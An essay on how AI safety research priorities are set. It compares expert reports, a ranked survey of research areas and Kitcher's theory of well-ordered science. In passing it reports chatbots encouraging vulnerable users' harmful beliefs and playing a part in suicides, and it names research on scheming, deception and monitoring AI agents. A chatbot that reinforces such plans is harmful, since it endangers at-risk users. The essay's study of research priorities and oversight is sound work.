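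They also put new emphasis on open-weight models, which were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks, and on the risk that companies will lose track of their own safety work as they hand more of it to AI. A new opening chapter sorts the priorities into seven policy areas for governments and funders: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control.

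Within each area, the chapter lists the research that experts consider most urgent. It doesn't rank the areas, and Bengio and colleagues concede in their conclusion that contributors disagree about how to prioritize the objectives. A foundation choosing between DNA screening and a trial of how chatbots affect mental health would learn from the report that contributors think both deserve study, but not which should come first.

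### A survey that ranked research areas

O'Brien and colleagues surveyed 53 specialists to produce a ranking of research areas. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran the survey from December 2024 to March 2025. The team took most of its 105 research areas from a recent review of the field and refined them in conversations with about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written the papers used as examples of each area, and about one in ten replied. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew best and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that an area was important and that it was tractable.

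O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Between them, the respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area. The team dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76. The top five and the bottom three were:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
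| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
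| 74 | Why very large networks can still learn well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training methods tend to favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training searches for a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The respondents preferred practical testing to theory, partly because they were asked what $10 million could achieve in two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such a short time frame puts slow research at a disadvantage.

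The scores are also cruder than the multiplication suggests. A 4 means that someone agrees with a statement, not that the area is twice as important as one with a 2. The survey's threshold for severe harm (100 deaths or $10 billion) hides large differences. A project that would prevent 200 deaths and one that would prevent human extinction could both earn a 5 for importance. A chatbot that makes ten million people slightly lonelier wouldn't count as severe harm unless somebody could link it to deaths or large losses. The choice of threshold is a value judgment, but a reader who sees only the final ranking could easily mistake it for a technical finding.

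### What experts are good at

The best reason to ask experts is that they know what is feasible. Few people outside the field could guess that $10 million would do much more for tests of hacking ability than for controls on who can access a model. But experts' knowledge of feasibility is uneven. The sixteen who rated research on finding hidden abilities in models nearly agreed about its tractability, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.4 points. The twelve who rated research on building provably safe AI systems had a standard deviation of 1.7 on a five-point scale. A funder should trust the first group's average much more than the second's.

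Experts can also work fast. Bengio and colleagues published their report in July 2026, two months after the conference, and it already covered the jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Surveys tend to be slower. O'Brien and colleagues started consulting experts in October 2024 and published in May 2025. They noted that by then, new kinds of models had raised problems their questions didn't cover.

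### Who gets asked

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area highly for both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders, but it is weaker than they suggest because they invited people who worked on these topics and asked them to rate the areas they knew. Researchers who thought a topic was hopeless would mostly have left it. Some respondents also had a direct interest in the answer. Of the 31 who favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent. They may well be right, but their field would receive the money.

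The clearest effect of self-selection was that all six areas on fairness, and every area on ethics, accountability and privacy, fell out of the ranking because too few people rated them. The team had written to another 45 experts in categories that were short of responses, but this wasn't enough. Hardly anyone who knew about fairness took part, so the missing scores don't mean that specialists considered it unimportant, but a funder who worked down the ranking would still never come to it.

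One of the missing areas was research on ways to limit the concentration of power in AI, so a funder who relied on O'Brien and colleagues alone would have found no score for it. The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in 2026 were chosen differently, and they did assess the risk of such concentration. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included risk managers from financial firms and other large companies as well as professors and staff of government safety institutes. One of them argued that the risk is so persistent because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

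Neither panel was large compared with the profession. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the few powerful voices that dominate public debate, and the priorities of technology companies, represent what researchers think. A survey with more responses represents AI researchers better, but it still doesn't show what anyone else thinks.

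Funders and experts sometimes overlap. Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's largest private donors, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus as a member of the Future of Life Institute. The 2025 contributors included Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whose work foundations such as Coefficient Giving have funded. If a foundation funds certain kinds of research, the people who do it become the recognised experts, and their advice may then seem to confirm the foundation's choice.

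Contributors' employers are another possible source of bias. People from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei all contributed to the 2026 edition. Some of the text suits companies. It presents safety research partly as a way to give "maximal space for innovation", and its chapter for policymakers describes safety worries as an obstacle to AI adoption. It also highlights "areas of mutual interest", which are topics that rivals can share with little disadvantage. Focusing on these areas is a sensible basis for cooperation, but it favours research that no powerful participant objects to.

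The report still criticizes the companies. Bengio and colleagues write that market incentives failed to prevent some prominent incidents that researchers had known how to avoid for years. They call for stronger accountability, more reporting by developers, and research on how outside authorities could monitor the models that companies use internally. If company staff tried to keep criticism out, they didn't succeed. Their influence is more likely to be in what the report omits, which is much harder to detect.

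### Whether experts ignore everyday harms

Child safety is one of the seven policy areas in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. This is good evidence against the broadest version of a charge critics often make, that AI safety experts worry about hypothetical catastrophes and ignore the harms people already suffer. Bengio and colleagues want research to include better measurement of how often this happens and how it affects children. But they consider the science fairly mature, and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that others can't easily remove. Experts can therefore take a harm very seriously and still think that more research isn't the main remedy.

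Bengio and colleagues also address mental health, reporting that chatbots have played a part in suicides, sometimes by encouraging vulnerable people's harmful beliefs and plans. They propose trials of the effects on users' mental health, with a cautious release that widens in stages, as with new drugs. They also want research on how to recognise users who may be at risk.

The charge is more convincing on jobs and discrimination. The policy area on AI agents in the economy focuses on making agents reliable and secure, and none of its listed priorities concerns the workers whom agents might replace. Labour and inequality appear elsewhere, among the social effects that researchers should measure in real-world settings. Discrimination has no policy area of its own. Bengio and colleagues say that current research greatly under-emphasises AI's effects on society, so they partly agree with the critics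 on this point.

Another weakness is that the experts responded to new harms only after many people had been hurt. Bengio and colleagues present the attention to both sexual deepfakes and psychological harms as a response to events since the 2025 conference. Some of those affected may have noticed the harms sooner. The paper cites an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. Anyone setting a research agenda could have read these public posts. None of the employers listed for the 2026 contributors is a children's charity, a trade union or a mental health organisation, although people who work for such groups often hear about new harms early.

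## Kitcher's procedure for well-ordered science, step by step

Organisers could invite children's charities and trade unions to the next expert conference, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give their concerns relative to everyone else's. Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) offers a standard for that decision. Kitcher imagines ideal deliberators who represent a whole society and works out what research they would choose. The society's science is well-ordered if its agenda matches their choice. *COARA will not save science from the tyranny of administrative evaluation* (2024) traces the idea to the political philosopher John Rawls, who described a well-ordered society in a similar way.

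### Why neither a vote nor an objective scale will do

The simplest democratic standard would be to pursue a project if, and only if, most people would vote for it. Kitcher calls this vulgar democracy. A committee could meet the standard without holding votes, as long as it reliably funded whatever the majority would have picked. Kitcher objects that people's preferences often come from impulse or ignorance, and expects the standard to favor quick benefits and a few "hot topics" over questions whose importance takes some explaining. An AI safety budget might follow the headlines, with most of it going to research on suicides linked to chatbots one year and cyberattacks the next.

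Another approach is objectivism, Kitcher's name for the view that some ends are worth pursuing whatever people want. He sketches a version of it in *Organizing Inquiry*. Each person's life would have an objective level of value at each stage, depending on the person's freedom and resources. The best research agenda would be the one expected to most increase the total value across the population, after a deduction for large inequalities. A scale like this would also determine how many dollars to weigh against a life, which Saeri and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues each had to decide for themselves.

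Kitcher doubts that anyone can build the scale, because it is hard to separate what is good for a person from what that person wants on reflection, and nobody has a convincing way to add up the wellbeing of different people. He therefore starts from individual preferences and relies on democratic ideals to combine them. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, replies that valuing democracy doesn't commit anyone to letting democracy set the goals of science.

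Kitcher's model for combining preferences is a family deciding how to spend a free evening together. Each member suggests something and explains why, and how much, they want it. They learn what the options are like and which ones the others would hate. They may well settle on a plan that an initial vote would not have produced.

### From first preferences to a research agenda

Kitcher divides research into three phases: committing people and equipment to projects, carrying the projects out, and using the results. The procedure for the first phase has six steps.

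| Step | Who acts | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Learning | Deliberators | First preferences, and information about what each line of research could yield | Tutored preferences |
| 2. Exchange | Deliberators | Tutored preferences and the reasons for them | Preferences that allow for other people's needs |
| 3. Wish list | Deliberators | The revised preferences | One list of outcomes, each with a weight |
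| 4. Forecast | Disinterested experts | The wish list and the possible projects | The chance that each project will deliver each outcome |
| 5. Drafting | A disinterested arbitrator | The wish list, the chances, the moral limits and a range of budgets | The best agenda, or several, for each budget |
| 6. Choice | Deliberators | The draft agendas | A budget and a research agenda |

Suppose the deliberators include a mother whose son talks to a chatbot half the night, a translator who is losing work to AI, and an engineer who fears that people will lose control of it. They start with only a partial idea of what research could do for them. Kitcher would show them "significance graphs", maps of a field that trace why each question matters, whether for practical reasons or because people are curious. The translator might learn that economists can't yet separate AI's effect on hiring from that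 of other causes, and what data they would need to do so. The mother might learn how a trial could show whether chatbots cause dependence or merely attract lonely teenagers.

Each of them then considers how the possible research bears on goals they already had. They list the outcomes they would like research to promote and say how strongly they want each one. These preferences, called tutored preferences, are for outcomes rather than projects, so the translator asks for displaced workers to find decent jobs, not for a grant to a particular institute.

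They then explain their lists to one another. Kitcher assumes that they respect each other's wishes and want a list that doesn't badly underrepresent anyone's. They also know that they will be dealing with each other for a long time and that nobody can be expected to keep giving way. The engineer may argue that losing control of AI would ruin the lives of the other two as well. The mother may answer that her son is in trouble now. Both may change their weights after listening, but the engineer can't just tell the translator that job loss is too small to matter.

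The deliberators now need a single list. If they have all written the same one, with the same weights, they are finished. More probably, each has a favourite but would accept several others as fair. If exactly one list is acceptable to everyone, it becomes the collective wish list. If several are, they vote among those. If none is, they vote among all the lists that at least one of them considers fair.

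Voting can fail to produce a clear winner. One majority might prefer a list that puts children first over one that puts jobs first, another might prefer the jobs list over one that puts control of AI first, and a third might prefer the control list over the one that puts children first. No list would then beat both of the others. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every way of combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a few reasonable-sounding conditions. Kitcher accepts that his procedure can run into this problem and hopes that it does so only in far-fetched cases.

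The deliberators have now said what they want, but they don't know which projects would deliver it. To find people who do, they follow chains of deference. They choose a group they trust on science in general. That group names people it trusts on AI, and those people name specialists in, say, monitoring AI agents. Other chains lead to psychologists who study dependence and to labour economists. Kitcher disqualifies anyone with a personal stake in the project under discussion. This rule, applied strictly to AI safety, would exclude many of the best-informed people, including most of those O'Brien and colleagues surveyed. Kitcher recognises the difficulty in a footnote and avoids it by imagining ideal experts, who know everything the real ones know and have nothing to gain.

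The experts estimate how likely each project is to deliver each outcome on the list. For research that aims to prevent a harm, the useful estimate is how much a project would raise the chance of avoiding it. If the experts disagree, can give only a range, or have rivals whom some deliberators trust more, Kitcher replaces the single figure with a record of what each group of experts estimated and how much support that group has among deliberators who know its past performance.

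The arbitrator combines the wish list with the forecasts. For each possible budget, the arbitrator considers every way of dividing the money that respects the moral limits on research, and looks for the one with the highest expected value:

expected value of an agenda = the sum, over all outcomes on the wish list, of (weight of the outcome × chance that the agenda delivers it)

The arbitrator contributes no values or forecasts of their own, at least when the experts agree. If they disagree, the arbitrator has to judge which agendas best fit the views of most of the people deliberators usually regard as experts.

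The deliberators make the final choice, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote. They decide how large the budget should be as well as what it should fund. With little money, the best agenda might be trials on chatbot dependence and tools for monitoring agents, while a larger budget might add a long study of displaced workers. The mother, the translator and the engineer would have to decide whether that study was worth the extra cost. Foundation staff seldom face this exact question, because the donors have already decided how much to give.

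### Real institutions only have to match the result

Kitcher does not suggest that any country should stage these discussions. Real people are less patient and fair than ideal deliberators, and their time is valuable, so Kitcher thinks a vast national conversation modelled on the procedure would probably be an extraordinarily bad idea. Dale Jamieson, who reviewed the book in *Science's Social Responsibility* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2002), also takes Kitcher to mean that policy has to match what the process would have produced, without anyone having to go through it.

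A private foundation could therefore meet the standard without consulting anyone, if its staff funded what ideal deliberators would have chosen. A single lucky match would not be enough, because perfectly well-ordered science needs institutions that *invariably* produce the right agenda. Kitcher regards this as an ideal for real institutions to approximate. A foundation whose priorities depend on two donors' convictions would have trouble showing that it meets this condition, even in a year when it funds all the right things.

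*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) draws a different lesson from Kitcher. It argues that people should choose the research questions even if an AI understood human values perfectly and could predict their choices, because letting the AI choose would bypass the deliberation through which a community decides what it cares about. This argument fits the story of the family better than it fits Kitcher's 2001 definition, under which an AI that always predicted correctly would do just as well.

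The standard also depends on whom the deliberators represent. In 2001, Kitcher gave seats only to representatives of the society that pays for the research, in proportion to the size of each group. But these representatives must first learn what outsiders need and think about people not yet born. Kitcher rejected including the whole human species in the deliberation because its members might share no democratic ideals. On this view, Americans choosing American AI research would have to hear how job losses might affect call-centre workers in Manila, but those workers would have no vote.

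### Moral limits and the use of results

In the second phase, researchers carry out the agenda as efficiently as they can within moral limits. Kitcher assumes that these limits always come from somebody's rights. The deliberators discuss who has rights and which methods would violate them, and defend their views by appealing to principles. If they can't agree on the limits, or on a fair compromise, the majority decides.

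The majority can still accommodate a minority that objects. Suppose the cheapest way to study emotional dependence is to analyse people's private conversations with chatbots, and some deliberators think this violates privacy. The others could give the outcome less weight, or pay more for a study of volunteers.

The third phase turns results into practical benefits. The agenda already reflected some intended uses, but Kitcher wants the deliberators to reconsider them because the research may have changed what they want. They revise the wish list, experts update their probability estimates, the arbitrator prepares options at different costs, and the deliberators choose a policy. For example, if researchers found a reliable way to identify users at risk of dependence, clinicians could use it to offer help and companies to find their most profitable customers. A deliberator who had wanted the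 research might now want strict limits on who could use it.

### Four ways of falling short

Nobody can list every possible institution and work out which would come closest to the ideal. Kitcher thinks we can still see where present practice probably departs from it, and he describes four problems. For AI safety, these are best treated as hypotheses to test.

Inadequate representation means that research, or its use, systematically neglects one group's interests in favour of other people's. Early neglect can perpetuate itself through what Kitcher calls the Nonrepresentational Ratchet. In Kitcher's hypothetical example, women would have preferred a contraceptive pill for men, but researchers developed one for women. Years of work then made the female pill cheaper and safer than any male pill could be at first. Women might now choose the female pill, but only because nobody offered them the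 male pill on equal terms. Something similar could happen in AI safety if early grants pay for tests of deception and train people to run them. The next project on deception would then look more tractable than one on discrimination, partly because of whom the first funders listened to.

A group's absence from the committees would not prove that its interests were neglected, as Kitcher points out, because other people may have looked after them. Low counts of papers, such as Silva's count of safety papers that mention race, suggest neglect but do not prove it either. A better model comes from medicine. In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) proposed a "fair-share" principle, under which research money for diseases that are about equally tractable should be proportional to the suffering they cause. They reported that malaria, pneumonia,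 diarrhoea and tuberculosis made up 21% of the world's disease burden but received 0.31% of health research funds. In 2001, research spending came to about $6 for each year of healthy life lost to malaria and $102 for each year lost to diabetes.

For AI, someone would have to compare the harm each risk does to each group with spending on research into that risk, check that the neglected research was promising, and ask informed members of the group what they wanted. The comparison works best for harms that people can already count, and would be of little use for loss of control. It can mislead even in medicine. *On the unfairness of the fair share principle for health research* (2025) objects that estimates of disease burden include only the immediate causes of ill health, so the fair share principle overlooks social causes and the public health research that addresses them. A tally of harms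 from individual AI systems could similarly miss the reasons some workers never recover from losing a job.

Kitcher's second problem, the tyranny of the ignorant, arises when most people undervalue a field's important questions because they don't know why those questions matter. One example might be a government refusing to fund the theory of how neural networks learn because voters want something useful by next year. But scientists' failure to get money is poor evidence of this problem, since a well-informed public might turn them down too. Jamieson doubts that Kitcher's ideal deliberators would fund particle physics, and the specialists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed gave theory about learning low scores. It would be better evidence if a representative group's support rose once the theory was explained to them, and if officials had rejected the work because they expected the public to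 dislike it.

In false consciousness, people support an agenda for reasons that aren't the real ones. This is harder to notice because the agenda itself may be exactly right. Kitcher's example is the Human Genome Project. Its champions told Congress about medical breakthroughs, and the public expected cures fairly soon. Most of the scientists cared more about large questions in biology, and the first practical result would be many genetic tests for conditions that doctors often couldn't treat. Kitcher thinks an informed public might well have backed the project for the scientists' reasons. The promise of cures still did harm, because it pressured researchers to produce quick solutions and drew attention away from problems such as genetic discrimination.

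An AI safety programme would have this problem if ministers presented it as protection against online scams while its researchers were mainly trying to control much more capable systems. Citizens might want that research if they knew its purpose, but the ministers' account would lead them to expect the wrong results, and they might cancel it when scams continued. An investigator could look for such a case by comparing speeches and press releases with the instructions given to grant reviewers, and by interviewing the researchers about their aims. The investigator would also need to check whether people who knew the real reasons still supported the work. If they didn't, the programme would instead have the wrong agenda.

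Kitcher's last problem, parochial application, occurs when people apply a principle to justify some research but nobody pursues other research, or other uses of existing knowledge, that the same principle supports. For example, one justification for sequencing the human genome was that it could prevent the births of children with devastating genetic diseases. Anyone who wants fewer children to have terrible lives should also care about the roughly one million American children who, by Kitcher's figure, lived in apartments with toxic levels of lead. People already knew how to remove lead, but no programme existed to do it. Kitcher suspects that this was because many of the families belonged to ethnic minorities, so parochial application can accompany inadequate representation.

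Sexual deepfakes of children could be a parallel case, since Bengio and colleagues think that progress depends more on companies adopting safeguards than on new science. If a funder kept paying for better detectors in the name of protecting children while nobody worked on adoption, it would be applying that principle parochially. To establish this, a critic would have to state the principle, list the other things it supports, and show that at least one of them would protect more children for the same money, or protect them more fairly.

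### Who should decide in practice

Kitcher thinks rich democracies mostly practise "external elitism", in which scientists and funders set the agenda together. Scientists keep trying to turn this into "internal elitism", in which they would decide alone. Kitcher's alternative is "enlightened democracy", a shortened, real-world version of the ideal deliberation. Its decision-makers learn from experts and hear every fairly widespread perspective in society.

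Kitcher rejects one possible defense of elitism, that funders already have to respond to the public as companies respond to customers. He argues that funders respond at best to untutored preferences, tend to overlook minorities, and may find it more profitable to change what people want. This worry seems fair when a company both sells a companion chatbot and funds research on its effects.

Kitcher finds another objection more powerful. A serious attempt to inform people might be impossibly slow, while a quick one might leave their opinions almost unchanged, which would bring back vulgar democracy. He admitted in 2001 that the sociological evidence to answer this didn't exist, and proposed trying democratic schemes, perhaps on a small scale, before assuming they must fail.

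### What changed in 2011

When Kitcher returned to the subject in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), he had a new worry that many Americans rejected evolution or doubted that people were warming the climate, although scientists overwhelmingly agreed on both. Irzık and Kurtulmus explain in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science* that restoring public trust in science became one of the main reasons for extending the ideal beyond the choice of research.

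The new version covers four parts of what Kitcher calls the system of public knowledge. Inquiry still means choosing problems and allocating resources. Submission concerns who may contribute findings and what standards, mostly ethical ones, they must meet. Transmission concerns people's access to knowledge and how they use it. Submission and transmission take over much of what the later phases did in the 2001 version. The main addition is certification, the process by which a finding becomes accepted as public knowledge. Ideal deliberators now help to decide how much evidence is enough, because the answer depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. If scientists wrongly conclude that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, many people could die, whereas the opposite mistake might only delay a useful product. Kitcher also adds "ideal transparency", which means that everyone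 can recognise and accept the methods scientists use to certify their claims.

The 2011 definition also changes who deliberates. It requires a conversation "embodying all human points of view, under conditions of mutual engagement", including those of future generations, although Kitcher had earlier called a deliberation of the whole species hopeless. The participants hold no false beliefs about the natural world, understand how a decision would affect one another, and give other people's desires the same weight as their own. This is a much more demanding standard for AI risks. The call-centre workers in Manila would now take part, and so would people born in 2200, who have a large interest in whether anyone loses control of AI before then.

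The conversation also has an aim that the 2001 procedure lacked. Participants seek a serious and equal opportunity for everyone to have a worthwhile life, according to Brown's review, *Science in a Democratic Society*, which shares the book's title. Richardson, in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society, Prometheus Books, 2011*, adds that Kitcher expects the agenda to give priority to the neglected diseases of the world's poor. The standard no longer depends on preferences alone, though Kitcher hasn't returned to a complete objective scale. A well-informed majority that was happy to ignore discrimination would now fail the standard more clearly than before.

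Brown also notes that Kitcher reversed an important step. In his 2001 account, scientists could determine which questions were significant, based on practical value and people's natural curiosity, and then inform the deliberators. In his 2011 account, a problem is significant because the ideal conversation would single it out, and Kitcher keeps the significance graphs only as an aid to communication. An AI researcher could still tell the deliberators what a theory of deception in models would explain, but not that the theory was significant.

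Gaillard (2013) points out in *The Governance of «Well-Ordered Science», from Ideal Conversation to Public Debate* that organised public debates on science always take up one field at a time, whereas Kitcher's ideal deliberators compare research programmes with each other. A public debate about chatbots alone, however good, would not settle how many researchers to move from chatbots to biosecurity.

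Kitcher's practical proposals in 2011 don't quite fill this gap. Small groups of citizens would go "behind the scenes" of research, learn from scientists, explain what they had learned to other people, and report back on the reaction. Kitcher favours a version of deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which a representative sample of the public learns about an issue and discusses it. Experts would present the scientific consensus and the evidence for it, the citizens would hear challenges to it, and the experts would reply. The citizens would endorse the consensus only after asking enough questions to resolve their doubts. This might help the public decide whether to believe a finding about AI, but it isn't a way to divide a research budget. Richardson notes that Kitcher's citizens would mostly carry information between scientists and the public,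 although they might sometimes arbitrate on hard questions of science policy. A panel that set priorities among AI risks would need more authority than that, and a way to weigh one risk against another.

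## Whether ideal deliberation is the right standard

Kitcher's standard compares a research agenda with the one hypothetical deliberators would choose. Critics have questioned why a hypothetical choice should have any authority and how anyone could find out what it would be. The answers affect whether a foundation could meet the standard by thinking hard in private or would have to consult real people.

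### Why an imaginary decision should count

Keren argues that the usual reasons for valuing democracy don't support a deliberation that never happens. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in public decisions improves people's characters, but the public doesn't take part when a foundation's staff imagine a discussion. Another reason is that democracies tend to choose well. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. Keren accepts that anyone can imagine a group that meets these conditions, but points out that imagining it doesn't reveal how the group would vote.

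Keren thinks equality is a more promising basis for Kitcher's ideal, but rejects it too. If everyone has an equal right to property, people may spend their own money on research that a democratic vote would turn down. Utilitarians would sometimes want unequal influence, because if two questions in astronomy have no practical use, the astronomers who would spend years on them have more at stake in the choice between them than anyone else. And people with equal political power might vote for a principle, such as priority for the worst off, and expect funders to apply it without imitating a vote.

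The astronomy example is weak when applied to AI safety, because the point of safety research is to protect other people. The argument from property shows that donors may choose their own agenda, but they can have a right to fund a bad one, and Kitcher is trying to explain what makes an agenda good. The argument about principles is harder to answer. Kitcher could reply that ideal deliberators who accepted a principle would choose an agenda that fits it. But then the principle would explain why the agenda was good, and the deliberation would only be a way of finding the principle.

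Keren would keep the imagined deliberation for roughly that purpose, as one check among several. If a funder's priorities differ from what informed and considerate people would approve, the funder should look for interests it has overlooked, although its priorities may still be right.

### Whether anyone can know what the deliberators would choose

In *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, Larroulet Philippi (2019) distinguishes ideal procedures from ideal answers. A fair election is an ideal procedure because the vote gives the winner the right to govern, so the country has to hold the vote. Kitcher's research agenda is an ideal answer because the list of projects is what matters, regardless of who draws it up, but nobody can work out what that list is.

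Rawls faced a similar problem and deliberately simplified it. His deliberators don't know what position they will hold in society, they all want the same basic goods, and they choose from a short list of principles. Even so, philosophers still disagree about which principles they would choose. Kitcher's deliberators face a harder problem, because they bring every human perspective with them and have to divide money among all possible projects.

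Kitcher has replied that such critics confuse an ideal with the means of reaching it, and that without an ideal, attempts at improvement are "leaps in the dark". He also argues that the deliberators would clearly endorse some principles, for example the fair-share principle for disease research. Larroulet Philippi answers that the deliberators might equally favour the diseases of the worst off, or reject the difficulty of treating a disease as a reason to give its patients less. Even if Kitcher were right about medicine, there is no such principle for comparing medicine with education or cosmology.

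The same difficulty arises within AI safety. Suppose $9 million is available for research on two harms. The first causes twice as much suffering, but progress on the second costs twice as much. Dividing the money in proportion to suffering gives $6 million to the first and $3 million to the second. Dividing it equally gives each $4.5 million, and aiming for equal expected progress gives $3 million to the first and $6 million to the second. Thoughtful people could defend any of these divisions, and Kitcher's description doesn't show which one ideal deliberators would choose.

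Kitcher's remark about leaps in the dark also overstates how much an ideal helps. Larroulet Philippi borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that people can recognise less discrimination against women as an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Knowing the perfect agenda might not even help a funder choose between two imperfect ones, since each could match it in different respects.

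Kitcher (2013) gives the most practical defence in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*. He proposes a systematic survey of what science has achieved and where it is promising, and a similar survey of human needs that includes countries too poor to fund much research. A representative group would study both and try to balance the available resources. Kitcher expects the group only to correct some present biases, not to reproduce the ideal choice. This seems achievable for AI risks, and expert surveys already supply part of the first step. But Larroulet Philippi is right that such a group could not reveal the ideal agenda, because no real group understands every line of research or cares about strangers' wishes as much as its own. A funder could still use the group's conclusions as evidence of what some informed people want.

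### From ideal conversation to real debate

Gaillard compared Kitcher's procedure with a national debate on nanotechnology that the French government commissioned in 2009. The organisers prepared an information file with the help of scientists and tested it on 15 lay people. Research bodies, environmental groups, trade unions and others added 51 written contributions. Anyone could attend the public meetings across France, but protesters forced the organisers to cancel some of them. The protesters expected the government to endorse nanotechnology whatever people said, and argued that joining the debate meant accepting its legitimacy and therefore the technology too.

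The protesters had some reason for suspicion. Research agencies were already inviting nanotechnology proposals during the debate. The government was supposed to announce its decisions soon after the debate ended, but did not publish its response until February 2012. The discussion also focused on regulation and risk and neglected the direction of research. Few members of the general public took part.

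Gaillard concludes that a real debate can't fully meet Kitcher's three conditions, which are that participants represent everyone, are well informed and care about one another's needs. Informing a representative group takes a long time, and people who already know the subject often have interests in it that discussion won't change. For example, a company that sells nanomaterials may still want to sell them however much it learns from a public meeting. Organisers also can't wait until everyone is fully informed, because that could postpone the debate forever. Gaillard suggests making one institution responsible for both the public discussion and the selection of research programmes, so that the discussion has a chance of affecting the selection.

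Organisers might try to avoid vested interests by choosing ordinary citizens with no previous stake or expertise. *Ordinary Citizens vs Stakeholders* (Fine, 2018) argues that Kitcher's conception of the public would in practice reinforce the oppression he wants to fight. In AI, excluding everyone with a stake would keep out company lobbyists, but also translators who had lost work and job applicants whom a biased system had rejected. It might be better to let such people give evidence and help write the questions, while a broader group makes the decision.

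Fernández Pinto (2015), in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher takes too little account of how commerce has changed the organisation of science. In AI, public debate would have the least influence over companies' research on their own unreleased models.

### Trust as a reason to ask real people

People might also trust AI safety research more if they had a say in it. Irzık and Kurtulmus distinguish two kinds of trust in what scientists report. Basic trust is well placed when scientists honestly report the results of reliable research and people have good reasons to think so. Enhanced trust is well placed only if scientists also weigh the consequences of possible mistakes roughly as the public would, and people have reason to believe they do. A cautious investor might put some money into a venture on the advice of a competent gambler, but would put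 in much more on the advice of someone equally competent who shared the investor's caution.

Honest and skilful evaluators may announce that a new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon while accepting a 5% chance of being wrong, when most people would accept only 1%. Irzık and Kurtulmus's account therefore supports public input into standards of evidence. The account bears less directly on the research agenda. If researchers report no sign that chatbots harm children, parents need to know whether anyone looked hard enough to find such harm, and that depends on what funders chose to support.

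Consultation won't always lead people to agree on values. Irzık and Kurtulmus suggest that in the controversy over a false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, scientists thought mainly about public health and parents about their own child. Such parents could still have basic trust in the research. Most people also can't check the methods of climate science or AI evaluation themselves. Irzık and Kurtulmus propose that people judge the researchers by their expertise, record of honesty and conflicts of interest. Much company-funded AI research would do badly on conflicts of interest.

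A diverse group of researchers may help too. Irzık and Kurtulmus cite a study in which African American patients were more likely to follow medical advice from African American doctors, especially if they distrusted the medical system. They also worry that having experts tutor citizens, as Kitcher proposes, resembles indoctrination, and they want experts to learn from citizens too.

Trust is a better argument for real participation than for Kitcher's hypothetical kind, since a discussion that never took place can't reassure anyone. But gaining trust shouldn't be the aim in itself, because a company could hold an attractive public consultation, ignore the results and end up with more trust than it deserves.

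### Pamuk's alternative

In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk starts from how science works in practice. As King's College London summarises the argument, science is uncertain, incomplete and contested, and scientists' judgments about what is significant shape political decisions. Democracies therefore need ways to expose and challenge those judgments. Pamuk proposes institutions that support dissenting scientists, new structures for funding research, possible restrictions on dangerous research, and a "science court" in which experts argue opposing sides before a jury of citizens.

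In Democracy Paradox's interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy* (2021), Pamuk says that findings may be reliable for now but "are always incomplete". For example, according to LSE Impact Blog's *Politics and Expertise* (2022), research on making COVID-19 vaccines was a triumph, but neglect of the social causes of vaccine hesitancy led to lower uptake in some groups. The vaccine researchers had made no scientific mistake, and even a careful review of their trials would not have revealed that others had neglected to study hesitancy.

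Pamuk's approach avoids the problem that Larroulet Philippi identified, because a critic can point out a serious omission without knowing the perfect agenda. A court may be less suited to dividing a budget, because trials work best with two sides and a definite question, such as whether to fund research on training models to deceive. Dividing a budget among six kinds of AI risk would give the jury at least six sides to hear. A neglected subject also has few specialists to argue for it, so the court might need to pay people to prepare the case for funding it.

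### Whether a diverse public is more accurate

Some defenders of democracy make the bolder claim that a diverse group will choose better than a group of the best experts. Cremer and Kemp relied partly on this idea. Its main support is a theorem in Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*.

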